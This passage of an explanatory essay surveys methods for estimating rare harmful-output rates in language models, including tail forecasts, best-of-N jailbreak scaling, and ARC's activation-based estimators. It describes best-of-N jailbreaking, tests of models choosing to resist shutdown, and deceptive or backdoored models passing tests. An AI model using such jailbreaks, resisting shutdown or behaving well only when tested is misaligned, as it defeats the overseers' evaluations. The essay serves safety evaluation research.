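The forecasts depend heavily on a few queries. If Q(1,000) had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.6% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the theory applies.

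The same curve also forecasts the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It also forecasts the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harmful output if the model answers each of the n queries once. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky, because many small risks add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main test used requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues then made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

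Measuring the risk of so many queries by repeated sampling would have taken too many runs, so the study used a proxy, the probability that the model would respond with one fixed sentence of instructions. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, but the proxy leaves out responses that word the same information differently. To estimate the share of queries with risk above a threshold, the study used the probability of a key word within the sentence.

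For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the evaluation queries instead of the top ten. The table converts their average errors on a log scale into factors:

| Forecast | Typical error of the Gumbel method | Typical error of the log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest risk among n queries | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
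| Aggregate risk | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The Gumbel method was clearly better, but its errors were very uneven. Its forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

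A smaller test came closer to measuring real query risk. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses, or sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that it would not grow gave an error of about a factor of three. But 100 responses are too few to measure a risk much below 1%, so this is evidence about fairly common failures.

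Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were usually within about 15% of the true value. They caution that the model's answers may not reflect what it would do when it isn't choosing from a list.

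In all these tests, the deployment was at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic to me, since a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than a thousand. They also did not test a change in the input distribution, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

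### How much the wording matters

A forecast also depends on how the evaluation queries are worded. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword the StrongREJECT questions. It refused to reword four on biosecurity and produced 25 rewordings of each of the other 309, for a total of 7,725.

As with the xenophobia question, the estimated risk jumped for the question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. With the worst rewording, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from zero to 14%.

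Some of these jumps could reflect errors in the estimates, since picking the highest of 25 estimates favours any that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 of the questions by plain sampling, drawing 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk:

| Model | Questions with a harmful response, original wording | Questions with a harmful response, worst rewording |
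| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, though not all the rewordings have exactly the same meaning. One original question says that a credit card dispute is the only way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and Grok-3's version doesn't mention trickery. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer the milder question. But ordinary users would vary their wording at least this much, so we can learn little about the risk for a topic from the risk for one wording.

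### Inside and outside the observed range

Angell and colleagues use these rewordings to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. Let F(τ) be the probability that a random query has a risk of at most τ. If n queries are independent, the probability that all of them stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one exceeds it is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimate F(τ) as the fraction of evaluation queries at or below τ, without fitting a distribution to the tail. For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

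They tested this by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. The forecasts agreed well with the deployment queries at various thresholds. But the random split put rewordings of the same question in both sets. Each question had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all 25 landed in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, so that set almost certainly contained no new questions. Holding out whole questions would have been a harder test.

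The evaluation set had about 2,300 queries, which limits the thresholds at which the formula is useful. If exactly one of them exceeds τ, the forecast for 1,000 new queries is 35%, but a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%. If none exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. To forecast risks higher than any in the evaluation set, a tester has to assume a shape for the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

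That assumption can fail even if the input distribution never changes. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A set of 1,000 evaluation queries has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the phrase, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary queries. Those scores contain no information about the phrase, which would appear about 100 times in a deployment of a billion queries.

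Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of query risk could replace the fixed-sentence proxy in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The forecasts would then better reflect the risk of actual failure, but some queries would sometimes rank among the ten highest only because of sampling error. The fitted tail would also omit any route to failure that did not appear in the steered model.

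### Repeated attempts on the same requests

Later work takes a fixed set of harmful requests and extrapolates from a small number of attempts at each to a larger number. In an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker makes random changes to a request, such as to its capitalization, and keeps trying until the model complies. The share of requests that the model still hasn't complied with after N attempts often appears to fall as a power of N.

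*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this can happen. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. The average of this probability over many requests can fall much more slowly, because some requests have a very small p. The average follows a power law if the distribution of p has a power-law tail near zero.

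Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. This gives the approximation

share surviving N attempts ≈ (share surviving n attempts) × (n/N)ᵃ,

where a is a parameter fitted to the first n attempts. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 8% should survive 1,000.

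They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, had an error of 12 points because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar Beta fit to predict success over many attempts, and varies the number of attempts per problem to make better use of the sampling budget.

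Between 72% and 100% of the requests had succeeded after 1,000 attempts, so these failures were not rare. The fit also concerns the opposite end of the distribution from the one Jones and colleagues extrapolate. The success rate after many attempts depends on how many very resistant requests remain, while the risk in a deployment often comes mainly from the riskiest queries.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the success probabilities of different requests follow a distribution close to log-normal, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than the Beta distribution. The exponent therefore grows with the number of attempts, and a power law fitted to a small test predicts too few successes in a large one. Biroli fitted the model's formula to results from five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly using 100 randomly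 changed versions of each request and 300 responses to each version. The fit also predicted the results of a separate test with 10,000 changed versions of each request and one response to each version.

The choice of curve can matter a lot over that range. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 37% of requests survive 100 attempts. Extending the slope at that point as a fixed power law gives 3.7% surviving 10,000 attempts, while Biroli's formula gives about 0.4%.

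## Estimating from the model's activations without finding a failure

Every method so far requires observing some failures, whether on reweighted inputs, from a less safe model or under conditions where they are common. Sometimes no feasible search will find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. The only known way to find an input with a chosen hash is to try an impossibly large number of inputs. Importance sampling would find no such input and give an estimate of zero. But the probability is easy to estimate without finding one. If the output behaves like 256 fair coin flips, a random input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing any particular hash, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

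Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, derive this figure by going one operation at a time through the circuit that computes the hash, assuming at each step that the operation's inputs are independent. Nearly every intermediate bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is every output bit. Treating the output bits as independent gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. Plain sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish this probability from 2⁻⁵¹².

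The estimate assumes that the hash was picked without reference to the inputs. Suppose instead that a programmer chose a password, computed its hash, and built a model that misbehaves on any input with that hash. If one user in a million types the password, the failure rate is at least one in a million, and no analysis of SHA-256 alone would reveal this.

Activation extrapolation applies the same idea to language models, using a distribution fitted to the activations or logits from ordinary runs.

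### The presumption of independence

The assumption behind the hash estimate has a name, the presumption of independence. If someone has estimates of Pr(A) and Pr(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related, the default is

Pr(A and B) ≈ Pr(A) × Pr(B),

and they revise it if they later find a connection.

Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the two events were independent, x and x + 2 would both be prime about once in every (ln N)² numbers. But if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Accounting for this and other known connections raises the estimate by about 30%, and the result appears to agree with actual counts. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 gives an estimate that is far too high, because one of the two is always even.

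The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that triggers only when 20 features are active at once, each of which is active in 1% of runs. The example shows both the appeal and the danger of estimating from activations. Ten thousand runs would contain about 100 cases of each feature. That is enough to measure every frequency to within 10% and the product of all 20, 10⁻⁴⁰, to within about 50%, so sampling error is a minor problem.

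The independence assumption is a much bigger one. Suppose one input in a million activates all 20 features together. The true probability is then about one in a million, but each feature's frequency rises only from 1% to about 1.0001%. Checking pairs of features wouldn't help much either, because any two would occur together about 101 times in a million runs instead of 100, a difference too small to detect in ten thousand runs.

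Christiano and colleagues stress that a probability derived in this way does not include the chance that someone will later find a connection. For a very small estimate, that chance can matter more than the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰, but the developer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the features have a single common cause, which would make the true probability 1/100. The developer should then expect a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸, which is 32 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate.

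The independence assumption can fail even in a tiny circuit if two gates share an input. One of their examples has three random input bits and ends with two AND gates, followed by a gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each AND gate is 1 with probability 3/8. If the two were independent, the final output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But they share an input and usually output the same value, so the true probability is 25%.

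An obvious improvement is to account for known correlations. Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that does this for any correlations a user points out, but it often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. They listed six properties a good general estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. The methods below have no general theory to rely on, and each makes its own assumption about what is independent of what.

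### Fitting a bell curve to the gap between logits

Wu and Hilton include a simple baseline called Gaussian logit difference. For each run, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any token. This gap is zero if the target token has the highest logit and negative otherwise. The method then fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same mean and standard deviation as the gaps, and uses the area under the curve to the right of zero as its estimate.

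If the mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 1, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about one in a billion. If the gaps follow a bell curve, 65,536 runs are enough to get within about 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs for the same accuracy.

The estimate depends on a part of the curve that the data don't directly cover. The highest gap in 65,536 such runs would typically be about −1.7, so the method has to assume that the curve keeps its shape from there to zero. Small errors in the shape change the estimate a lot. If the standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the estimate would be 25 times higher.

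The method can also miss a separate group of failing inputs. Suppose one input in a million contains a phrase that always makes the target token win, while the gaps on all other inputs follow the bell curve. There is a 94% chance that none of the 65,536 runs contains the phrase, in which case the estimate stays at one in a billion, about a thousand times too low. If one run did contain it, a tester who looked at the individual runs would notice the failure, but a single gap of zero among more than 65,000 others would raise the estimate by only about 1%.

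In their tests, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact area under the curve with a formula that has a similar shape and four adjustable constants. They fitted the constants to the true probabilities of the target tokens, an advantage the method would not have in practice.

### Recombining activations from different runs

Their other method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't assume a bell curve. It splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent:

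1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations. In the test models, each of these is a list of 512 numbers.
2. "Whiten" the activations by shifting and rescaling them, so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Choose a direction d, and split each whitened activation into a part a that lies along d and a part b that contains everything else.
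4. Combine the a from every run with the b from every run. This gives n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them for which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 runs, pairing every a with every b gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, as many as the real runs that Wu and Hilton used for the ground truth. The method can count the pairs that produce the target token without checking each one. For any given b, the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval, so the method can sort the a's once and then look up how many fall in the interval for each b.

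The same runs can also be used for every target token, whereas the importance sampling algorithms had to start again for each one. As the Alignment Research Center points out, both logit methods work with any input distribution. They need samples from it but not the probability of any particular input, so a tester could run them on a collection of real user queries.

Recombining helps only if both parts contribute to the failure. To see how much, let a and b be single numbers that independently follow a standard bell curve, and suppose the target token wins when

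αa + βb > c, with α² + β² = 1.

The weighted sum also follows a standard bell curve, so the probability p of exceeding c is roughly e^(−c²/2). Among n samples, the largest a and the largest b are each about √(2 ln n). They usually come from different runs, but the method pairs them anyway, so the largest synthetic sum is about (α + β)√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to c and solving for n gives the approximate number of samples needed to see a synthetic failure:

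n ≈ p^(−1/(α + β)²).

If α and β are equal, (α + β)² is 2 and the method needs about p^(−1/2) samples, because each part only has to be moderately extreme, which happens with probability roughly √p. If α is 1 and β is 0, the method needs about 1/p samples, the same as plain sampling, because the failure depends on a alone and so pairing each a with a different b doesn't help.

| Ratio of the two weights | Samples needed | For a probability of one in a billion |
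| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | p^(−0.50) | 32,000 |
| 1 to 2 | p^(−0.56) | 100,000 |
| 1 to 5 | p^(−0.72) | 3.2 million |
| 1 to 10 | p^(−0.83) | 33 million |
| one part only | p^(−1) | 1 billion |

An even split is hard because a covers one dimension and b covers the other 511, so with most choices of d, nearly all of the influence would be in b. Wu and Hilton therefore look for an unusually important direction, and choose the one that points from the average activation to the nearest point, measured in the whitened space, that produces the target token. If the activations followed a bell curve in every direction, that point would be the most probable activation that produces the token.

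The method also needs a and b to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b are usually near zero, but on 1% of inputs both are large, each with a random sign, so their correlation is zero. If the model outputs the target token when both are large and positive, the true probability is 2,500 in a million. Each is large and positive on 0.5% of inputs, so recombining them gives 0.5% × 0.5%, or 25 in a million, a hundred times too low. Now suppose a and b are each large on 1% of inputs, again with random signs, but never on the same inputs. Their correlation is still zero and the method still gives 25 in a million, but the model never outputs the target token.

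Parulekar and Liu report that the errors on real models are mostly overestimates. They attribute this to extreme outliers in language models' activations, which whitening doesn't remove.

### How the two logit methods scored

Wu and Hilton tested both methods alongside the importance sampling algorithms, with the same tokens, budget and correction. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions, where lower is better:

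| Layers in the model | Best constant | Gaussian logit difference | Quadratic logit decomposition | Better of the two importance sampling algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

Gaussian logit difference did little better than using the same probability estimate for every token. Quadratic logit decomposition had 32% lower loss than this constant estimate on the smallest model, but only 18% lower on the largest.

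Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error on a log scale, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, the constant was typically wrong by a factor of 14, Gaussian logit difference by 12, quadratic logit decomposition by 9, and the better importance sampling algorithm by 5.

The results behind these averages varied widely between input distributions. On the four-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition reduced the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 for random English words, but only from 2.48 to 2.43 for hexadecimal digits. It had the lowest loss of the four methods in just one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, which was random Spanish tokens on the one-layer model.

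When Wu and Hilton ran quadratic logit decomposition with many more samples, its performance improved and then levelled off, still behind the importance sampling algorithms. An uneven split between a and b can't explain this, because enough samples would overcome it. They conclude that the limit comes from the independence assumption.

Even so, the Alignment Research Center is still more interested in activation methods, because they could work where finding a failure is intractable, as with the hash function. The test could not show this advantage because its target events, though rare, were not hard to search for in the way that a hash is. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the correction, the activation methods benefited because they rarely gave an estimate of zero.

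Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the final activations, without splitting them into independent parts. It then applies multilevel splitting to points drawn from this distribution. At each level, small random steps separate the copied points. These steps tend towards more typical activations, which keeps the copies from drifting into regions that are very improbable under the fitted distribution.

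With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and performed about as well on the two-layer model. With a loss that heavily penalises underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting avoids one assumption, but its estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution in a region with no observed activations.

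### Passing a distribution through the network

Both logit methods measure the final activations on ordinary runs and extrapolate. The Alignment Research Center's essay proposes calculating the distribution of activations instead, starting from the inputs and working through the network one layer at a time. It treats the model and the catastrophe detector as a single network whose output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the calculated probability that the output is 1.

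The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down, so the method approximates it after each layer. The simplest approximation is a Gaussian, which is specified by a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. The method computes the new means and covariances, then replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian with those means and covariances. This is the closest Gaussian to the true distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

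A layer with two activations is enough to show a step. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent, each following a standard bell curve. The layer's weights turn them into

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Then it applies a ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. Call the results r₁ and r₂.

| | Mean of each | Variance of each | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
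| Inputs x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the weights, z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After the ReLU, r₁ and r₂ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The variance of z₂ is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and its covariance with z₁ is 0.6 because both contain x₁. The values after the ReLU, such as the mean of 1/√(2π), come from standard integrals over the normal distribution.

Now suppose the detector fires when r₁ + r₂ is above 5. The sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.04, so 5 is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian estimate is 1.9 in 100,000, but the true probability is 2.6 in 1,000, more than 100 times higher. The means and covariances are all exact. The error comes from using a symmetric Gaussian for a distribution that the ReLU has made lopsided, with half of the values of r₁ at zero and the rest stretching out to the right.

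Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) try to correct for such shapes in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Wu and Hilton is by a different Wu, Gabriel.) Their method tracks cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the means and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and all cumulants from the third order up are zero for a Gaussian.

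They tested the method on simple networks with 256 activations per layer, random weights and Gaussian inputs. Each network had three ReLU layers followed by a layer that outputs 1 if its input is above 3. Tracking cumulants up to the third order took about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times too small for that many runs to detect, the typical error was below 30%. The method was more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small, or about one in 57 million. For smaller probabilities, no method was much more accurate than an estimate of zero.

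One alternative measured the mean and variance of the last layer's inputs by sampling and then fitted a bell curve, much like Gaussian logit difference. Most of its error came from ignoring cumulants above second order. Adding a sampled third-order cumulant made it more accurate, but not as accurate as calculating the cumulants through the network.

This is the best evidence so far that a layer-by-layer calculation can estimate the probability of a rare event without finding an example of it. But the networks were untrained, and Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random weights and would need changes even for partly trained networks. In a wide random network, each activation is a sum of many unrelated contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. Training creates relations between activations, and those relations might be what produces a catastrophe.

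### Modelling activations as independent features

The Alignment Research Center's second version describes each layer by a list of features instead of a mean and covariance. A feature is a direction in the activations, ideally one with a meaning, such as "the text is about chemistry". The model of a layer has m feature directions v₁ to v_m, each with its own distribution of strengths. To generate an activation, it draws a strength aⱼ for each feature independently and adds up

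a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m.

The method presumes that these features are independent, which may be more reasonable than presuming that individual activations are. It allows a feature's strength to have any distribution, so it can easily represent a feature that is almost always absent and occasionally very strong. If a catastrophe required 20 features at once, as in ARC's example, the method could estimate the probability of that combination even if no one had observed it.

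Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to find features, but they train them on activations from real runs. If catastrophic inputs are too rare to appear in those runs, nothing in the training leads the autoencoder to learn the features that matter for them. ARC's method instead derives each layer's features from its model of the previous layer. It chooses them to minimise a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which it calculates without samples. In principle, the calculation can include events that would never appear in a sample.

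ARC points out that the divergence is an average, so it mostly measures how well the features describe typical behaviour. The method could therefore leave out a feature for lethality, which might be crucial to the probability of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. ARC would like a measure that gives more weight to the differences that affect the catastrophe estimate, but says defining one is a major open question.

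### Correlations that the layers forget

ARC also considers the layer-by-layer scheme fundamentally flawed, for two reasons that apply whatever distribution is used. One is that the description of a layer doesn't record how the network computed each activation.

ARC's example uses a pseudorandom function h, which outputs 0 or 1 about equally often in a pattern too complicated to predict. The first layer of a network receives x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer receives a pair (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if h(x) equals y. Since the first layer always sets y to h(x), the network always outputs 1.

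A layer-by-layer method can't track the relation between x and h(x), so after the first layer it treats y as a coin flip independent of x. At the second layer, it treats the recomputed h(x) as another independent coin flip. Two independent coin flips match half the time, so the method estimates 50% when the true probability is 100%.

More comparisons can make the error much larger. Suppose the network makes 30 of them, each with a different pseudorandom function, and behaves catastrophically only if all 30 match. It would behave catastrophically on every input, but the estimated probability would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A few ordinary runs would expose this mistake, but not if the network made the comparisons on only one input in a trillion.

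The simplification at each layer introduces an error, and the method implicitly assumes that errors at different layers are unrelated. They may well be related in a trained model if several layers process the same information in similar ways. ARC hopes that a better method could detect that both layers depend on h(x) and represent h(x) as one coin flip, which would give the right answer here. This would require modelling the activations of all layers together.

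### Activations that no input could produce

One problem with a joint model of all the layers is that the fitted distribution will usually give some probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce. In a real run, the activations are always consistent with one another because they all come from the same input. Quadratic logit decomposition readily creates such impossible combinations when it joins half of one activation to half of another.

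These impossible combinations can dominate the estimate. For example, a network might check in two places whether its input is in French, and do something catastrophic if the results differ. On real inputs they never differ. If they have a one in ten thousand chance of differing under the fitted distribution, the estimate will be at least that high, although the true probability is zero.

The natural fix, allowing only consistent activations, would bring back the search for failing inputs, which activation methods are meant to avoid. Every consistent set of activations comes from some input, so the fitted distribution would amount to a distribution over inputs. The estimate would then be the exact failure rate for those inputs, which is above zero only if at least one of them fails.

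ARC illustrates this with a function on N possible inputs. The function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and telling the two cases apart takes an infeasible amount of computation. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N). A method restricted to consistent activations would have to give zero instead, unless it somehow established that the special input exists.

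ARC concludes that a good estimate probably can't come from any single distribution over activations. It suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no single distribution could have them all. The cumulant method of Wu and colleagues already works somewhat like this. It tracks the first few orders of cumulants and treats the rest as zero, although any distribution with a nonzero third-order cumulant also has infinitely many nonzero higher-order ones.

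## How accurate an estimate from a model's internals can be

Complexity theory limits how accurately any method can estimate probabilities from a model's internals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that accurately estimating the probability of an arbitrary event is at least NP-hard, even when a computer can quickly check whether the event has happened. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve one in every case. ARC therefore aims only for an estimate good enough to expose a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

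### Why accuracy is out of reach in general

The best-known problem of this kind is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables with "or", and any variable may have a "not" in front of it. The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Suppose a model's input is n true-or-false values, and it misbehaves exactly when they satisfy a given 3-SAT formula. Its failure rate on uniformly random inputs is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, which is zero if there are none and at least 2⁻ⁿ otherwise. An estimator that always came within a factor of ten of the true rate would have to return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve 3-SAT.

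This argument applies only to relative error, since plain sampling easily achieves a small absolute error. It also applies only to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for the formulas or models that arise in practice.

### A best guess for 3-SAT

ARC uses 3-SAT to show how far a best guess can go. Its example has five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

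A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways to set them, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a random assignment would satisfy all three with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. The exact figure is 20 of the 32 assignments, or 62.5%. The estimate is slightly high because no assignment violates two of these clauses at once, so more assignments violate at least one clause than would if the clauses were independent.

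The guess gets worse when most of the variables have the same sign, meaning that they mostly appear without a "not" or mostly with one. Take six variables arranged in a ring, with one clause for every three neighbours:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (x₄ or x₅ or x₆) and (x₅ or x₆ or x₁) and (x₆ or x₁ or x₂).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives (7/8)⁶, or about 29 of the 64 assignments. The true number is 39. The product is too low because the clauses are not independent, since an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy all of them together.

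ARC's correction is to assume independence only among assignments with the same number of true variables. If m of the n variables are true, an assignment violates a clause without any "not" only when all m of them lie outside that clause. This happens for a fraction C(n−3, m)/C(n, m) of the assignments, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For the ring formula, the calculation goes as follows:

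| True variables | Assignments | Chance that one clause holds | Estimated number satisfying all six | Actual number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 6 | 22 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 14.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | | 40.7 | 39 |

The correction reduces the error from 26% to 4%, but it still treats all the variables alike, and one lopsided variable can change the estimate a lot. If a variable appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not", the half of all assignments that make it true satisfy all 20 clauses, which raises the estimate about sevenfold. Correcting for one such variable is easy, but it is harder to combine the corrections for many. ARC describes a way to combine them with linear regression, which has a lower average error over random formulas but can give probabilities below 0 or above 1.

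All of these calculations can be done without finding a satisfying assignment. With 155 clauses, the simple multiplication gives a probability of about one in a billion, which would take billions of runs to measure by plain sampling.

### A random formula and a trained network

Multiplying the clause probabilities gives the right answer on average for a randomly chosen formula. Any fixed assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying a clause with random signs, so the fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula, averaged over all formulas with C clauses, is exactly (7/8)^C.

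The estimate is right on average but can be far off for a particular formula. With 20 variables and 140 clauses, it is about 8 in a billion. There are about a million possible assignments, so a formula has 0.008 satisfying assignments on average, and at least 99% of formulas must have none. The true probability is zero for those formulas and at least one in a million for the rest, which is more than a hundred times the estimate. A computer can check a million assignments, but each extra variable doubles the number, and with a few hundred variables the average may be the best guess anyone can compute.

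Suppose instead that an engineer first picks a secret assignment and then writes 140 clauses that it satisfies. The formula might look like a random one, but the probability is now certainly at least one in a million. Someone who treated the formula as random would give an estimate more than a hundred times too low, an error they would avoid if they knew how the engineer made it.

A trained network is like the engineer's formula in this respect. Training selects the weights for what they make the network do, so the failure rate of an average random network is almost no guide to the failure rate of a trained one. ARC hopes to account for this selection by following the training process, which had the information needed to build whatever is in the network and ran in a feasible amount of time. A second process might therefore run alongside training, start from an estimate that treats the network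 as random, and update the estimate with each change to the weights.

ARC calls an estimate competitive with an AI system, or with the process that trained it, if the estimate uses all the information that the system or the process used, even if it isn't accurate in an absolute sense. ARC hopes that if a model sometimes decides to act catastrophically, some of that information will reveal it.

Access to the training process may be essential. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. It would hide everything about a program except the output it gives for each input. If a model's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had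 watched the training could have recorded each piece of structure before it became hidden.

Nobody has settled what such notes would look like. The overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it exactly, but only by repeating the whole training run. The notes might therefore be a series of programs that reproduce the network, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

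### The matching sampling principle

"Using all the information that the model used" is hard to test. Since 2025, ARC has worked towards a more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Hilton calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. He says that if random sampling can estimate some mathematical quantity, then "there ought to be some mechanistic algorithm that estimates it just as well". He adds that the algorithm might need to be told what structure to use. For instance, a backdoor (a hidden trigger built into a model) may be impossible to detect efficiently without a hint.

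"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the algorithm must deduce its answer from how the model works, without ever assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. A simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs. It would change its answer only if given an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

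This addresses a weakness of testing. A deceptive model behaves well on the test inputs for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, so testers who generalise from those inputs without knowing the reason can wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

The formal version of the principle has three parts. Suppose a tester could afford N runs of the model. For every type of model there should be an estimator that

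- takes about as much time as N runs,
- has a mean squared error no greater than that of sampling with N runs, and
- is mechanistic.

The estimator is an algorithm that receives an explanation of the particular model. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the model's weights, and people may find it just as hard to read. An explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same model.

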